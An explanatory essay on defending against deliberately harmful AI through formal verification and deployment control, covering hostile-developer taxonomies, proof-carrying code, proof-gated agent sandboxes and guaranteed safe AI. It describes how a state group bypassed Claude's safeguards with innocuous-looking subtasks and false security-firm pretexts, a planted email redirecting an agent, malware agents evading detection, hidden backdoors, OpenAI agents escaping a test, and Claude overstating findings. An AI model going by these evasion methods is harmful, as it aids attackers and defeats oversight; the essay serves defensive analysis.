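# Defending against deliberately harmful AI systems: what verification and deployment control can do

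## Identify the hostile developer the defence must stop

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Most of its technical methods are for developers who want a safe system but might fail to build one. A hostile developer is a person, group or state that builds or alters an AI system intending it to do harm. Such a developer has no reason to use those methods, so a defence has to work without the developer's goodwill. Most proposals rely on either verification or deployment control. Verification means establishing, by proof or by inspection, what a system will and will not do before anyone relies on it. Deployment control means stopping people from running or reaching a dangerous system, whether or not anyone could have made it safe.

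Formal verification, the strictest kind of checking, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, so a proof is only as good as its specification. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model or alter it by training it further. Deployment means putting a system into use in the world, as when a company opens a model to customers or a criminal starts one on a rented server.

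### The problem that remains if safety research succeeds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave, which would give them a reason to let people switch them off. Even if researchers overcame every obstacle to building provably beneficial AI, he writes, two jobs would remain: winning broad agreement on the design and making sure that people deploy only systems that follow it.

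Russell is fairly hopeful about agreement on standards, because early failures would damage whole industries, which gives firms a commercial reason to want standards. He is not hopeful about enforcement. He warns that the next "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world could remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. Russell calls this a "hugely magnified version" of the problem of malware, software written to do damage, and he sees no grounds for optimism in the record against malware.

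Russell's villain wants to rule the world but destroys it by accident. Such a person would welcome safety research that makes a powerful system obey its owner, but would have no use for a design that protects everybody else. Methods for making a system obey work as well for a tyrant as for a hospital, so progress on control can make a hostile developer more effective.

A year later Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, put the point to a subcommittee of the US Senate. He listed four lines of research on systems that are safe by design:

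- systems that learn human preferences;
- systems that can answer only through provably sound reasoning;
- systems whose overall behaviour engineers can derive from well-understood parts;
- formal methods in computer science generally.

He told the senators that none of them addresses the possibility that bad actors will deliberately deploy highly capable but unsafe systems for their own ends. He expected freely available AI software to make this more likely, and he thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible.

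The regulation Russell recommends in the same testimony has the same problem, because it depends on the provider having a market to lose. He wants governments to license providers and take misbehaving systems off the market, and he wants every provider to build in a working way to shut its system down.

Russell's case rests on an imperfect analogy with malware. Malware costs little to write and runs on ordinary computers, whereas the most capable AI needs advanced chips that very few companies can make. Russell himself relies on this difference when he suggests building computers that refuse to run software without evidence that it is safe.

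### Harm on purpose and harm by mistake

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by whether the problem arises before or after deployment. The causes are deliberate action, mistakes, the system's environment, and changes the system makes to itself. His examples range from everyday cases to very remote ones.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
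|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A military builds a robot soldier; an insider sabotages the code | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | A complete program arrives from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A self-improving system stops following its built-in rules |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the goal of a system that was meant to cure cancer | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system past human level strips out its own safeguards |

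The hostile developer belongs in both rows of the "on purpose" column. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers deliberately harmful AI the most important problem in AI safety and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs a harmful system can also include every defect from the other columns. He adds that sceptics who regard the dangers of AI as side effects of particular designs, which may never appear in practice, cannot explain away dangers that a designer adds deliberately.

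This argument is sound about how bad a deliberately harmful design could be, but it doesn't address how likely one is. A malicious developer still has to get the system to work, usually with less money, hardware and staff than the leading laboratories have. Yampolskiy's claim about the difficulty of defence is better supported, though for a reason he doesn't state. A developer who learns of an accidental fault will normally help the defender by fixing it, but a hostile developer will work to keep the fault in, and knows the system better than anyone else.

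In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) conclude from this that a safety mechanism is not functional unless it is designed to resist malevolent people. Their timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 excludes hacking and other intentional causes, so it can't be used to judge how often people do harm on purpose.

In the grid, Yampolskiy oddly files under "by mistake" both an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce its version of religious law and a Western AI that enforces liberal democracy, since each side would call the other's system malevolent. But the makers got what they intended, and the disagreement is about whether it counts as harm. Yampolskiy concedes the difficulty, writing that telling a "malevolent AI" from a merely better weapon is an important research problem.

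In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) list eleven kinds of people and groups that might create harmful AI, and describe the list as far from complete. It covers militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, villains seeking world domination, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", psychopaths who want a place in the history books, and criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame. It also includes people who deny that AI is dangerous and skip precautions to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

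The deniers do not really belong on the list, because they intend no harm. The others differ in how easily they can be deterred. A corporation or a criminal wants to profit afterwards, and so has reason to fear punishment and a system that runs out of control, while a doomsday cult fears neither. Pistono and Yampolskiy do not estimate how many people of each kind exist or how capable they are, so the list is best read as showing that hostile developers can have many different motives.

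### Four cases for testing a defence

A checking procedure may detect what a developer does, but it cannot detect the motive. Four cases, defined by the developer's actions, cover most of the possibilities.

One kind of hostile developer ignores all checks and runs a system on private machines. An audit, licence or required proof has no effect on this developer unless it is a condition of access to something they need, such as chips, weights or a network connection.

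Another developer submits the system for checking but hides a backdoor in it, which is behaviour that appears only under a condition the developer chose. This developer appears to cooperate because approval brings users or access to sensitive networks. The defence then depends on whether the check can find the backdoor despite the developer's efforts to hide it.

A third developer adapts somebody else's model, in one of two ways. The developer may steal the weights or download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), then retrain the model to drop its refusals. The original maker cannot withdraw that copy. Or the developer may use a model that stays on a company's servers, and wrap it in software that gives it tools, instructions and a false account of what the work is for. This creates a hostile system without changing the model, but the company still sees the requests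 and can close the account.

The last case is a state, which may use any of these methods. It differs from the others because it can use its own data centres, legally exempt itself from rules, and protect the people who do the work. Rules that rely on governments for enforcement leave a gap when the government is the one breaking them.

### What hostile developers have done so far

The first well-known attempt to create a deliberately harmful AI system was probably not serious. In April 2023 somebody took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out its own steps towards a goal, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) recounts that the resulting "ChaosGPT" searched the web for the most destructive weapons and tried to recruit a second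 AI agent, which replied that it was focused only on peace. Its only effect outside the program was two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies it as a modified Auto-GPT running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have cut off its access to the model at any time. The case shows that writing a hostile goal for an AI system takes little effort.

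Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the primary account of the attacks by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that the group had built an attack framework around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

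This campaign combines two of the four cases, because the developer was a state and it built its system around another company's hosted model. The state trained no model of its own and mostly used freely available hacking tools. It depended on Anthropic, which was able to notice the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation. Claude's errors also helped the defenders, because it overstated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which is describing its own product and can see only what happens on Claude.

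Criminals sell malware written with AI, and by 2026 they were also selling access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a seller with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware, ordinary malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026), underground shops known as "LLM Mixers" resell stolen access to chatbots and other language models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These sellers supply people who misuse AI models, but don't build the models themselves. They also weaken the provider's main remedy, closing the account, because the account belongs to a victim of theft.

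Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the espionage group's method has spread to every class of actor the company investigated, including lone individuals. One example is GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and when one had, they rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That figure counts only users whom one provider caught, and many of them may have built nothing.

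Researchers also found AI systems in 2026 that their makers had designed for attack from the start. The security company Symantec ran a decoy AI service to attract intruders and captured the full instructions of an agent with about 74 tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent's makers meant it to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, using models hijacked from strangers. The decoy did not execute the tools, so the capture is evidence of the agent's design but not of its effectiveness.

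Google found a comparable system, exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compared software before and after each security update to identify the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack on machines that had not installed the update, and launched the attack by itself. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that the system used several models, some of them running locally. No provider monitors a model on the attacker's own machine, so exploit_agent comes closer than the other systems to the developer who ignores all checks, even if other people trained the models.

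People who use AI to do harm may cause a different harm from the one they intend. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that it says an AI agent ran from break-in to encryption. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records but, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*, it never saved the key, and the payment address in its ransom note was a placeholder from public documentation. The victim could not have recovered the data by paying, and the criminals could not have collected the ransom. This is a small-scale version of Russell's Dr. Evil, who sets out to dominate and destroys instead. Which case the attack fits depends on where the model ran, because a hosting company could have cut it off, but nobody could have done so on the attacker's own hardware.

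Accidents should be treated separately from hostile acts, even when they look the same from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Werner, in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, notes that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its usual safeguards for the test and holds it responsible for failing to contain the result. In Yampolskiy's grid this is a mistake. OpenAI did not want Hugging Face attacked and had every reason to repair its containment afterwards, but better containment does not stop a developer who wants the agent to get out. The distinction hardly matters to the victim, and a defence at the target can ignore it. The incident is still relevant to the hostile case, because someone with the same system can order it to do what it can do by accident.

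None of these accounts describes a hostile developer who trained a highly capable model from scratch, which is some evidence that doing so is still hard or that using someone else's model is easier. They also don't describe any model that passed an inspection with a backdoor inside, but this is much weaker evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-hidden backdoor would have left nothing to report.

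## Have the computer check a program from a developer it does not trust

Anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it or why. If every step follows from earlier ones by accepted rules, the conclusion holds, even if the author is dishonest. A recipient can therefore use a safety proof from a malicious developer, but has to check the proof and decide what it must establish, rather than take the developer's word for either.

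George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a working system on this principle. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way to run small programs from untrusted users inside an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole computer. The program's supplier, or producer, delivers it with a proof that it obeys the safety policy of the receiving computer, or host. The host checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee call this proof-carrying code, and they contrast it with a cryptographic signature, which shows where a program came from but not whether it is safe.

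### From a published policy to an accepted program

The method has four steps.

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure for turning a program into a logical statement, the rules of inference that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the host promises will be true when it starts the program.
2. The producer writes the program, works out the statement that would make it safe (the verification condition) and searches for a proof. The producer then sends the machine code and the proof together.
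3. The host derives the verification condition again, from the machine code it has received.
4. A small program, the checker, tests whether the proof really proves that condition. If it does, the host can run the program as often as it likes without further checks. Otherwise the host rejects it.

The third step protects the host from a hostile producer. Attaching a valid proof about a different, harmless program doesn't work, because the host checks the proof against a condition it derived itself from the program it received. Changing the program afterwards normally changes the condition, so the old proof no longer works. If someone alters both the program and the proof and they still pass the check, the altered program also obeys the policy. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the 1997 paper that set out the theory, Necula therefore considers the method safe without an outside authority to vouch for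 the producer.

The producer has to find the proof, which is harder than checking it. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and no procedure can determine, for every program, whether a proof exists. Loops are especially difficult because a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand. The checker doesn't have to search, because it only confirms that each step of the proof applies a permitted rule. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of code.

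Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, and the host took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check one. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the Berkeley Packet Filter, a system that checks each memory access as the filter runs. But these programs had only 8 to 47 instructions and no loops. Necula and Lee warn that a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, which would make checking slow too.

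### A program that sums an array

Suppose the host stores *n* numbers at consecutive memory addresses, starting at address *a*, and asks an untrusted producer for a program that adds them up. To keep the arithmetic simple, each number occupies one address. The policy forbids writing to memory and allows the program to read an address *x* only if *a* ≤ *x* < *a* + *n*. The producer sends this:

```
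i := 0
total := 0
while i < n:
    total := total + memory[a + i]
    i := i + 1
return total
```

The only instruction that could break the policy is the one that reads `memory[a + i]`. The producer supplies the loop invariant *i* ≥ 0, and the host derives a condition with three parts, which must hold for all values of *a*, *n* and *i* that the precondition allows:

1. **Start:** 0 ≥ 0.
2. **Read:** if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *a* ≤ *a* + *i* < *a* + *n*.
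3. **Next pass:** if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *i* + 1 ≥ 0.

The "start" part of the proof is plain arithmetic. The "read" part follows from adding *a* to every term of 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, which gives *a* ≤ *a* + *i* < *a* + *n*. The "next pass" part holds because adding one to a number that is not negative cannot make it negative. The invariant therefore holds on every pass, and every read is inside the permitted range however long the array is. A real proof also needs the host's precondition to guarantee that *a* + *n* is less than 2<sup>64</sup>, because a 64-bit processor wraps round to zero when a sum gets too large. Necula and Lee's proof rules have to account for the same wrapping.

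Suppose the producer changes `i < n` to `i <= n`. The loop then makes one extra pass and reads the address just past the end of the array, where the host might keep a password. The host derives a new "read" part from the changed program: if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* ≤ *n*, then *a* ≤ *a* + *i* < *a* + *n*. The old proof relied on *i* < *n*, which the changed program no longer guarantees, so the checker rejects it. The producer can't repair the proof, because the new statement is false. When *i* equals *n*, it requires *a* + *n* to be less than itself.

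The check would not catch a different change, `i < n - 1`, which makes the program leave out the last number but read nothing outside the range. The producer can prove the new condition with one extra step. The policy covers which memory the program reads but not whether it adds correctly, so the host accepts a program that returns the wrong total. If the host uses that total to decide how much to pay somebody, the wrong total may be all the producer wanted.

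### What the host still has to trust

The trusted base is the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. Proof-carrying code removes the producer and the producer's compiler and theorem prover from the trusted base, which still includes the checker, the rules of inference and the program that derives the verification condition.

In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) reports that this last program has 23,000 lines of code in one implementation, and that a bug in it would lead the host to check a proof of the wrong formula. In the array example, a bug that treated `<=` as `<` would make the host derive the original condition for the altered program and accept the old proof. A hostile producer has good reason to look for such a bug, even though an honest one would seldom run into it.

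Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, shrinks the trusted base by removing the condition generator. He describes in logic what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and builds the policy into those descriptions. For example, an instruction that reads from memory has a defined result only if the program may read that address. Otherwise, the described machine has no next step. A program counts as safe if the described machine can never reach a state with no next step, wherever in memory the program is placed.

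The producer has to prove this from the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic. Earlier systems had built-in rules about types of data, but here the producer must prove those rules too. The host then has to trust only the checker, the description of the instructions and the policy. The description came to about 1,600 lines for a large part of the instruction set of the Sparc, a processor of the time.

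Appel's version makes the producer's job harder. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula keeps the larger and "somewhat less trustworthy" verifier because it requires less work from producers and has worked on very large programs. A host that expects attacks has more reason to choose Appel's version, since a flaw that a hostile producer can exploit usually does more harm than extra work for honest producers.

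Both approaches rely on the physical machine behaving as described. Necula and Lee's description of the processor deliberately leaves out its timing and its cache (a small store of recently used data), so a proof based on that description can't rule out that a program leaks a secret through its running time.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's programme for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want to extend this check from small programs to AI and the equipment around it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, define three building blocks:

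- A **provably compliant system** is hardware, software, a social arrangement or some combination that provably meets a formal specification. One example is a graphics chip that cannot run a program unless the program carries a valid proof.
- A **provable contract** is secure hardware that checks a physical action against a specification before allowing it. It might control a drone or a machine that makes DNA.
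- A **provable meta-contract** applies the same kind of check to the creation and alteration of contracts, for instance by fixing the vote needed to change one.

They apply these to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. In their scheme, the design software will not produce a virus without a proof that it is safe for humans, and data-centre chips will not run uncertified AI. Neither the DNA machine nor the drones will operate without a proof.

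Tegmark and Omohundro claim that AI carrying proofs, together with compliant hardware, can "eliminate misuse". If the AI stays on a company's servers, they argue, a user cannot talk it into doing something it provably cannot do. If anyone can download the AI, they argue that a user still cannot make a copy break the rules, because the hardware would not run it. This second argument depends entirely on the hardware, so they call for global standards that bind every provider of sufficiently powerful machines.

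They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will "generally not be neural networks", because language models' inner workings look too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would translate these into ordinary code with proofs. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) describes a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic procedure to extract its method as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

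Addition is a favourable case because, unlike summarising a legal dispute, it has a short, exact definition and a method that children learn at school. Tegmark adds that most of a large language model's parameters seem to store facts instead of algorithms. He hopes researchers can separate the two and prove things about the smaller, algorithmic part, but the addition experiment doesn't test this.

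They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that proof is the only reliable route. By that theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, which a capable enough adversary may find. This is right in principle for a machine that someone has described completely. But a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show there is a flaw. And no one has a complete description of the laboratories, markets and people that an AI system affects.

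The claim that the scheme eliminates misuse holds only if the host insists on a proof, the policy covers the harm, and somebody can find proofs about the system in question. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of their scheme do not exist yet, and that malicious people can currently run open-source models on whatever hardware they can get. ChaosGPT, their example, is not such a case, because it ran on OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have refused to run it.

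### Proofs about an agent's actions

Researchers have since relaxed the third condition by leaving the neural network unverified and requiring a proof about each action it attempts. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested this in passing. The most direct attempt so far is *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which runs an AI agent inside a gatekeeper program called the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Each request to use a tool must carry a proof, written in the formal language Lean, that the agreed constraints will hold throughout the operation. The proof must cover every outcome that the tool's formal description allows and every hidden fact consistent with what the agent can see. As in Necula's method, the Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove.

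In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels that an agreed procedure has rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the family's passport go only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it reads a planted email and tries to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock rejects both requests because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so it doesn't need to detect the agency's motive or the deception in the email.

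Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, and provide a Lean-checked version of the theory. Their guarantee still requires that the Airlock isolate the agent and that the tools be described accurately. For example, if a payment service accepts instructions by another route, the proof about the budget no longer protects the family's money. The travel session is an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost.

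Other recent systems use part of the idea. CaMeL, a 2025 system that Ciliberto and colleagues use for comparison, enforces written rules about which tool calls may run, without a separate proof for each call. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that the party relying on an agent set a policy and the agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to its actions. The verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all its private data, which would suit a producer who refuses to reveal how a system works.

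*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes software for running agents. The software's central checks come with proofs. One theorem establishes that when an agent creates another agent, it cannot give the new agent more authority than it has. Agents can write their own tools, but L3M accepts a tool only if it stays within the agent's existing permissions. The design assumes that an attacker has taken over the model through something it read, and it limits the damage to what the agent had permission to do. The protections also depend on the person who grants the agent's initial permissions being trustworthy. If a hostile developer ran L3M, that developer would grant those permissions, so the protections would keep the agent within limits the developer chose.

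Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem covering a whole session and no proof that malicious source code cannot affect the host while L3M loads it. "Proof" also has a looser meaning in some of this work. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a 2026 proposal called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions uses the word for approval receipts and other records. These records help show who was responsible for an action, but unlike a mathematical proof, they do not establish that the action is safe.

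### Which hostile developers meet the checker

In Necula and Lee's system, the computer that requires the proof is also the one at risk, so its owner has a good reason to require it. With harmful AI, the computer's owner may be the attacker and the victim may be someone else. Ciliberto and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in their own scheme, since an agreement can serve both parties while harming outsiders. For example, two criminals could use an Airlock to make sure that neither cheats the other.

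A hostile developer who runs a system on his own computer can choose not to install a checker, and then a good policy and easily found proofs make no difference. Chips that enforce the check would change this if he could not get any others.

A state can build its own hosts and write its own policies. It may even value the method, because its commanders could use a proof that a weapon obeys only them.

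Someone who adapts another developer's model faces a check only if the computer running it requires one. If he has downloaded or stolen the weights, he can avoid the check by running them on his own machine. Retraining the model would invalidate any proof that came with it, but this matters only if the host requires a proof. If he uses a model on a company's servers, the company can require a check, but it needs a policy that separates attacks from legitimate work. Judging each task separately would have allowed many of the steps in GTG-1002's espionage campaign, while banning such tasks would also have stopped real security testers.

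Proof-carrying code works best against a developer who submits a system with a backdoor. The proof has to cover every possible input, so the host doesn't need to guess what triggers the backdoor. Suppose the producer of the summing program adds an instruction to read address *a* + *n* whenever the first number in the array is 4711. Tests on random arrays would almost certainly miss this. But the host adds to the condition that if the first number is 4711, then *a* ≤ *a* + *n* < *a* + *n*. Since the array could start with 4711, the producer would have to prove this inequality, which is false because *a* + *n* is not less than itself.

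The same check is much harder to apply to a large neural network. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right that such networks are too messy to verify easily, a host that demanded proofs about them would reject programs from honest developers too. The host could instead run the network inside something like the Airlock, where a backdoored agent could not break the contract, whatever triggered the backdoor. The agent could still do any harm the contract did not rule out, such as hiding a security flaw in software it was asked to write.

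## Write down what counts as harm

The checks on the array program and the travel agent worked because somebody could write the policies in a few lines: read only these addresses, and spend no more than €2,000. Most of the harm people fear from AI happens outside the program, to patients, voters or other people's servers. A proof that rules out such harm also needs a precise description of those people and servers.

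In 2024 David Dalrymple, Steve Omohundro and other researchers set out a general scheme for such proofs, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which other people can check, proving that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

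The guarantee can be a probability. A proof might establish that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its specification, but only in a world that behaves as the model describes. The chance of harm in the real world is then at most the sum of three numbers:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + σ

Here ε is the limit that the proof establishes. The proof does not provide δ, the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, or σ, the chance of a harm that the specification leaves out.

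The other two can easily be much larger. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and make developers show that they stay below it. Its example limit for biological weapons made with AI is 1 in 100,000. Suppose a developer's proof puts the risk below 1 in 1,000,000 and the specification is complete, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model is wrong. The developer has then shown only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the regulator's limit, and a stronger proof would hardly lower that figure.

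### What a hostile developer gains by supplying each part

A company might sell a machine for making DNA, together with a proof that nobody can use it to make a dangerous virus. A hostile company would like to supply all three parts itself.

An AI system that supplied the verifier could get anything approved. The host can prevent this fairly easily by checking the certificate with its own program, as in proof-carrying code. Tegmark estimates that such a checker takes about 300 lines of Python, and the same checker works for every proof in the same formal language.

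A developer who writes the specification can leave out the harm he intends. He might list every known dangerous virus but not the one he has designed, or ban only exact matches, so that a sequence with one altered letter passes. Outside experts can read the specification and object to it, but they have to notice that something is missing, which is harder than finding a mistake in the text.

The world model is the best place to hide a deliberate flaw. Suppose the specification forbids any sale that would let a customer obtain a dangerous virus, but the company's world model leaves out the fact that customers can join short pieces of DNA by hand. The pieces are harmless in that model, so the proof is valid, yet the machine sells a customer all the pieces needed to make the virus. Every honest world model also leaves things out, because nobody can model everything, so an inspector would have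 trouble telling a deliberate gap from an ordinary simplification.

The host should therefore write the specification and the world model itself, but a hostile developer can still search for an unsafe design that passes. Omohundro compares the scheme to bridge-building, where engineers follow written rules and their bridges can stand for centuries. He wants to translate such rules into Lean so anyone can check whether a design follows them. A critic replied that an engineer could follow every rule and still deliberately build a bridge that collapses, because the rules were written for engineers who want their bridges to stand.

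Omohundro accepts that present engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and argues for proofs that cover every action a specified kind of adversary could take. This is the right standard, but it makes the world model harder to write. If the model is wrong about one DNA sequence in a billion, ordinary customers will almost never order that sequence, but a hostile customer who knows about the error will.

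### An unknown fault in somebody else's server

Some supporters of proof-carrying code doubt these proposals, and one of them gave this example in 2024. A developer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or that it never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. With better tools, he might prove that it follows a complete description of its intended behaviour. Now suppose that an old version of MySQL, a widely used database program, contains an undiscovered fault that a certain series of ordinary requests triggers. How could the developer state, let alone prove, that his program will never send that series to a server somewhere on the internet?

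The difficulty shows when the two properties stand side by side:

- **Memory:** for every input, the program reads and writes only inside its own memory.
- **Servers:** for every input and every server that the program might contact, the program's messages do not make that server fail.

The memory property depends only on the program and its inputs, and the checker has a full description of both. The server property also depends on every server the program might contact, so the checker would need the code of all of them. A rule against sending anything that could affect another machine would be easy to state, but it would prevent the program from doing anything useful online.

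A hostile developer makes this worse because he may already know about the fault. Attackers look for flaws that a program's makers have not discovered, and keep them secret. The person writing the specification then has to forbid something that only the attacker knows about.

Software is still an easy case compared with biology. An investigator can copy all of a server's code and run it until the fault appears, but nobody has such a copy of a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has around 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, reads Tegmark and Omohundro's paper as calling for DNA machines that prove their products are safe for humans, though Omohundro disputes that reading.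 In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) estimates that such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles.

The thousand years is a figure of speech, and a proof doesn't have to simulate every atom. Physicists can prove that a swinging pendulum without friction never gains energy, however long it swings, without calculating each swing. But nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for proving what a new virus would do to a person.

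For persuasion, developers lack both a world model and a specification of harm. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email, a social media post or a political speech, so the developer cannot tell whose mind the world model should describe. Developers also cannot define deception as saying false things, because a genuine photograph with a misleading caption deceives people too. A hostile developer could build a propaganda system that provably states only facts from an approved encyclopaedia, and choose those facts to mislead people.

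### One answer for two users

Even a perfect description of a model's behaviour may not settle whether the model is harmful, because the harm an output does can depend on who receives it. Suppose a hospital's security officer and a ransomware gang each ask an AI model to list the weak points in the hospital's network, using the same words and supplying the same data. The model has no other information about them, so it gives both the same answer, or has the same probability of giving each possible answer. A specification that describes only the model must therefore allow the answer in both cases or forbid it in both. Forbidding it stops the officer from using it to protect the hospital, and allowing it helps the gang.

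To separate the two, the specification has to refer to something outside the model, such as a permission that the hospital has signed cryptographically. A company that hosts the model can check the signature, which only the hospital can produce, before it passes on the request. GTG-1002 passed a weaker test in its espionage campaign, when its operators told Claude that they did defensive work, which anyone can claim. The signature check works only while the model stays on the company's servers.

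Software wrapped around a model can also change what the model does in the world. Hatfield-Dodds makes this point against "tool AI", systems that answer questions but take no actions of their own. A user can ask the tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the exchange in a loop, which turns the tool into an agent. A proof that the tool only produces text would still be true, but it would not rule out harm by the robot.

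### Prove less about the world

Omohundro replies that his critics misunderstand his proposal, which is to design new systems so that people can verify them, not to verify whatever systems already exist. This answers a common objection based on the proof that no procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. That result doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

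He also describes a more modest DNA machine than the one Hatfield-Dodds criticizes. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them, and the machine would refuse to make any others. The proof would then have to show only that the machine holds a valid signature for every sequence it makes. That involves digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but not a model of the human body. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark assumed a list of approved sequences and were not proposing software that works out which ones are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism doesn't apply to this kind of machine.

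In the modest version, people decide what counts as harm. The board can make mistakes, and researchers with a new sequence have to wait for its decision, but a hostile customer can't overrule it. Omohundro would start with infrastructure, such as software and cryptography that a stated class of attackers provably cannot break. The list of permitted actions there is often short. This approach would not work for a chatbot, because no board could approve every sentence in advance.

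Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint is that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. But threat modelling is also a way of writing down what counts as harm, and nobody can write a good formal specification without doing it first. His objection is strongest where the formal step adds a lot of work but barely reduces δ.

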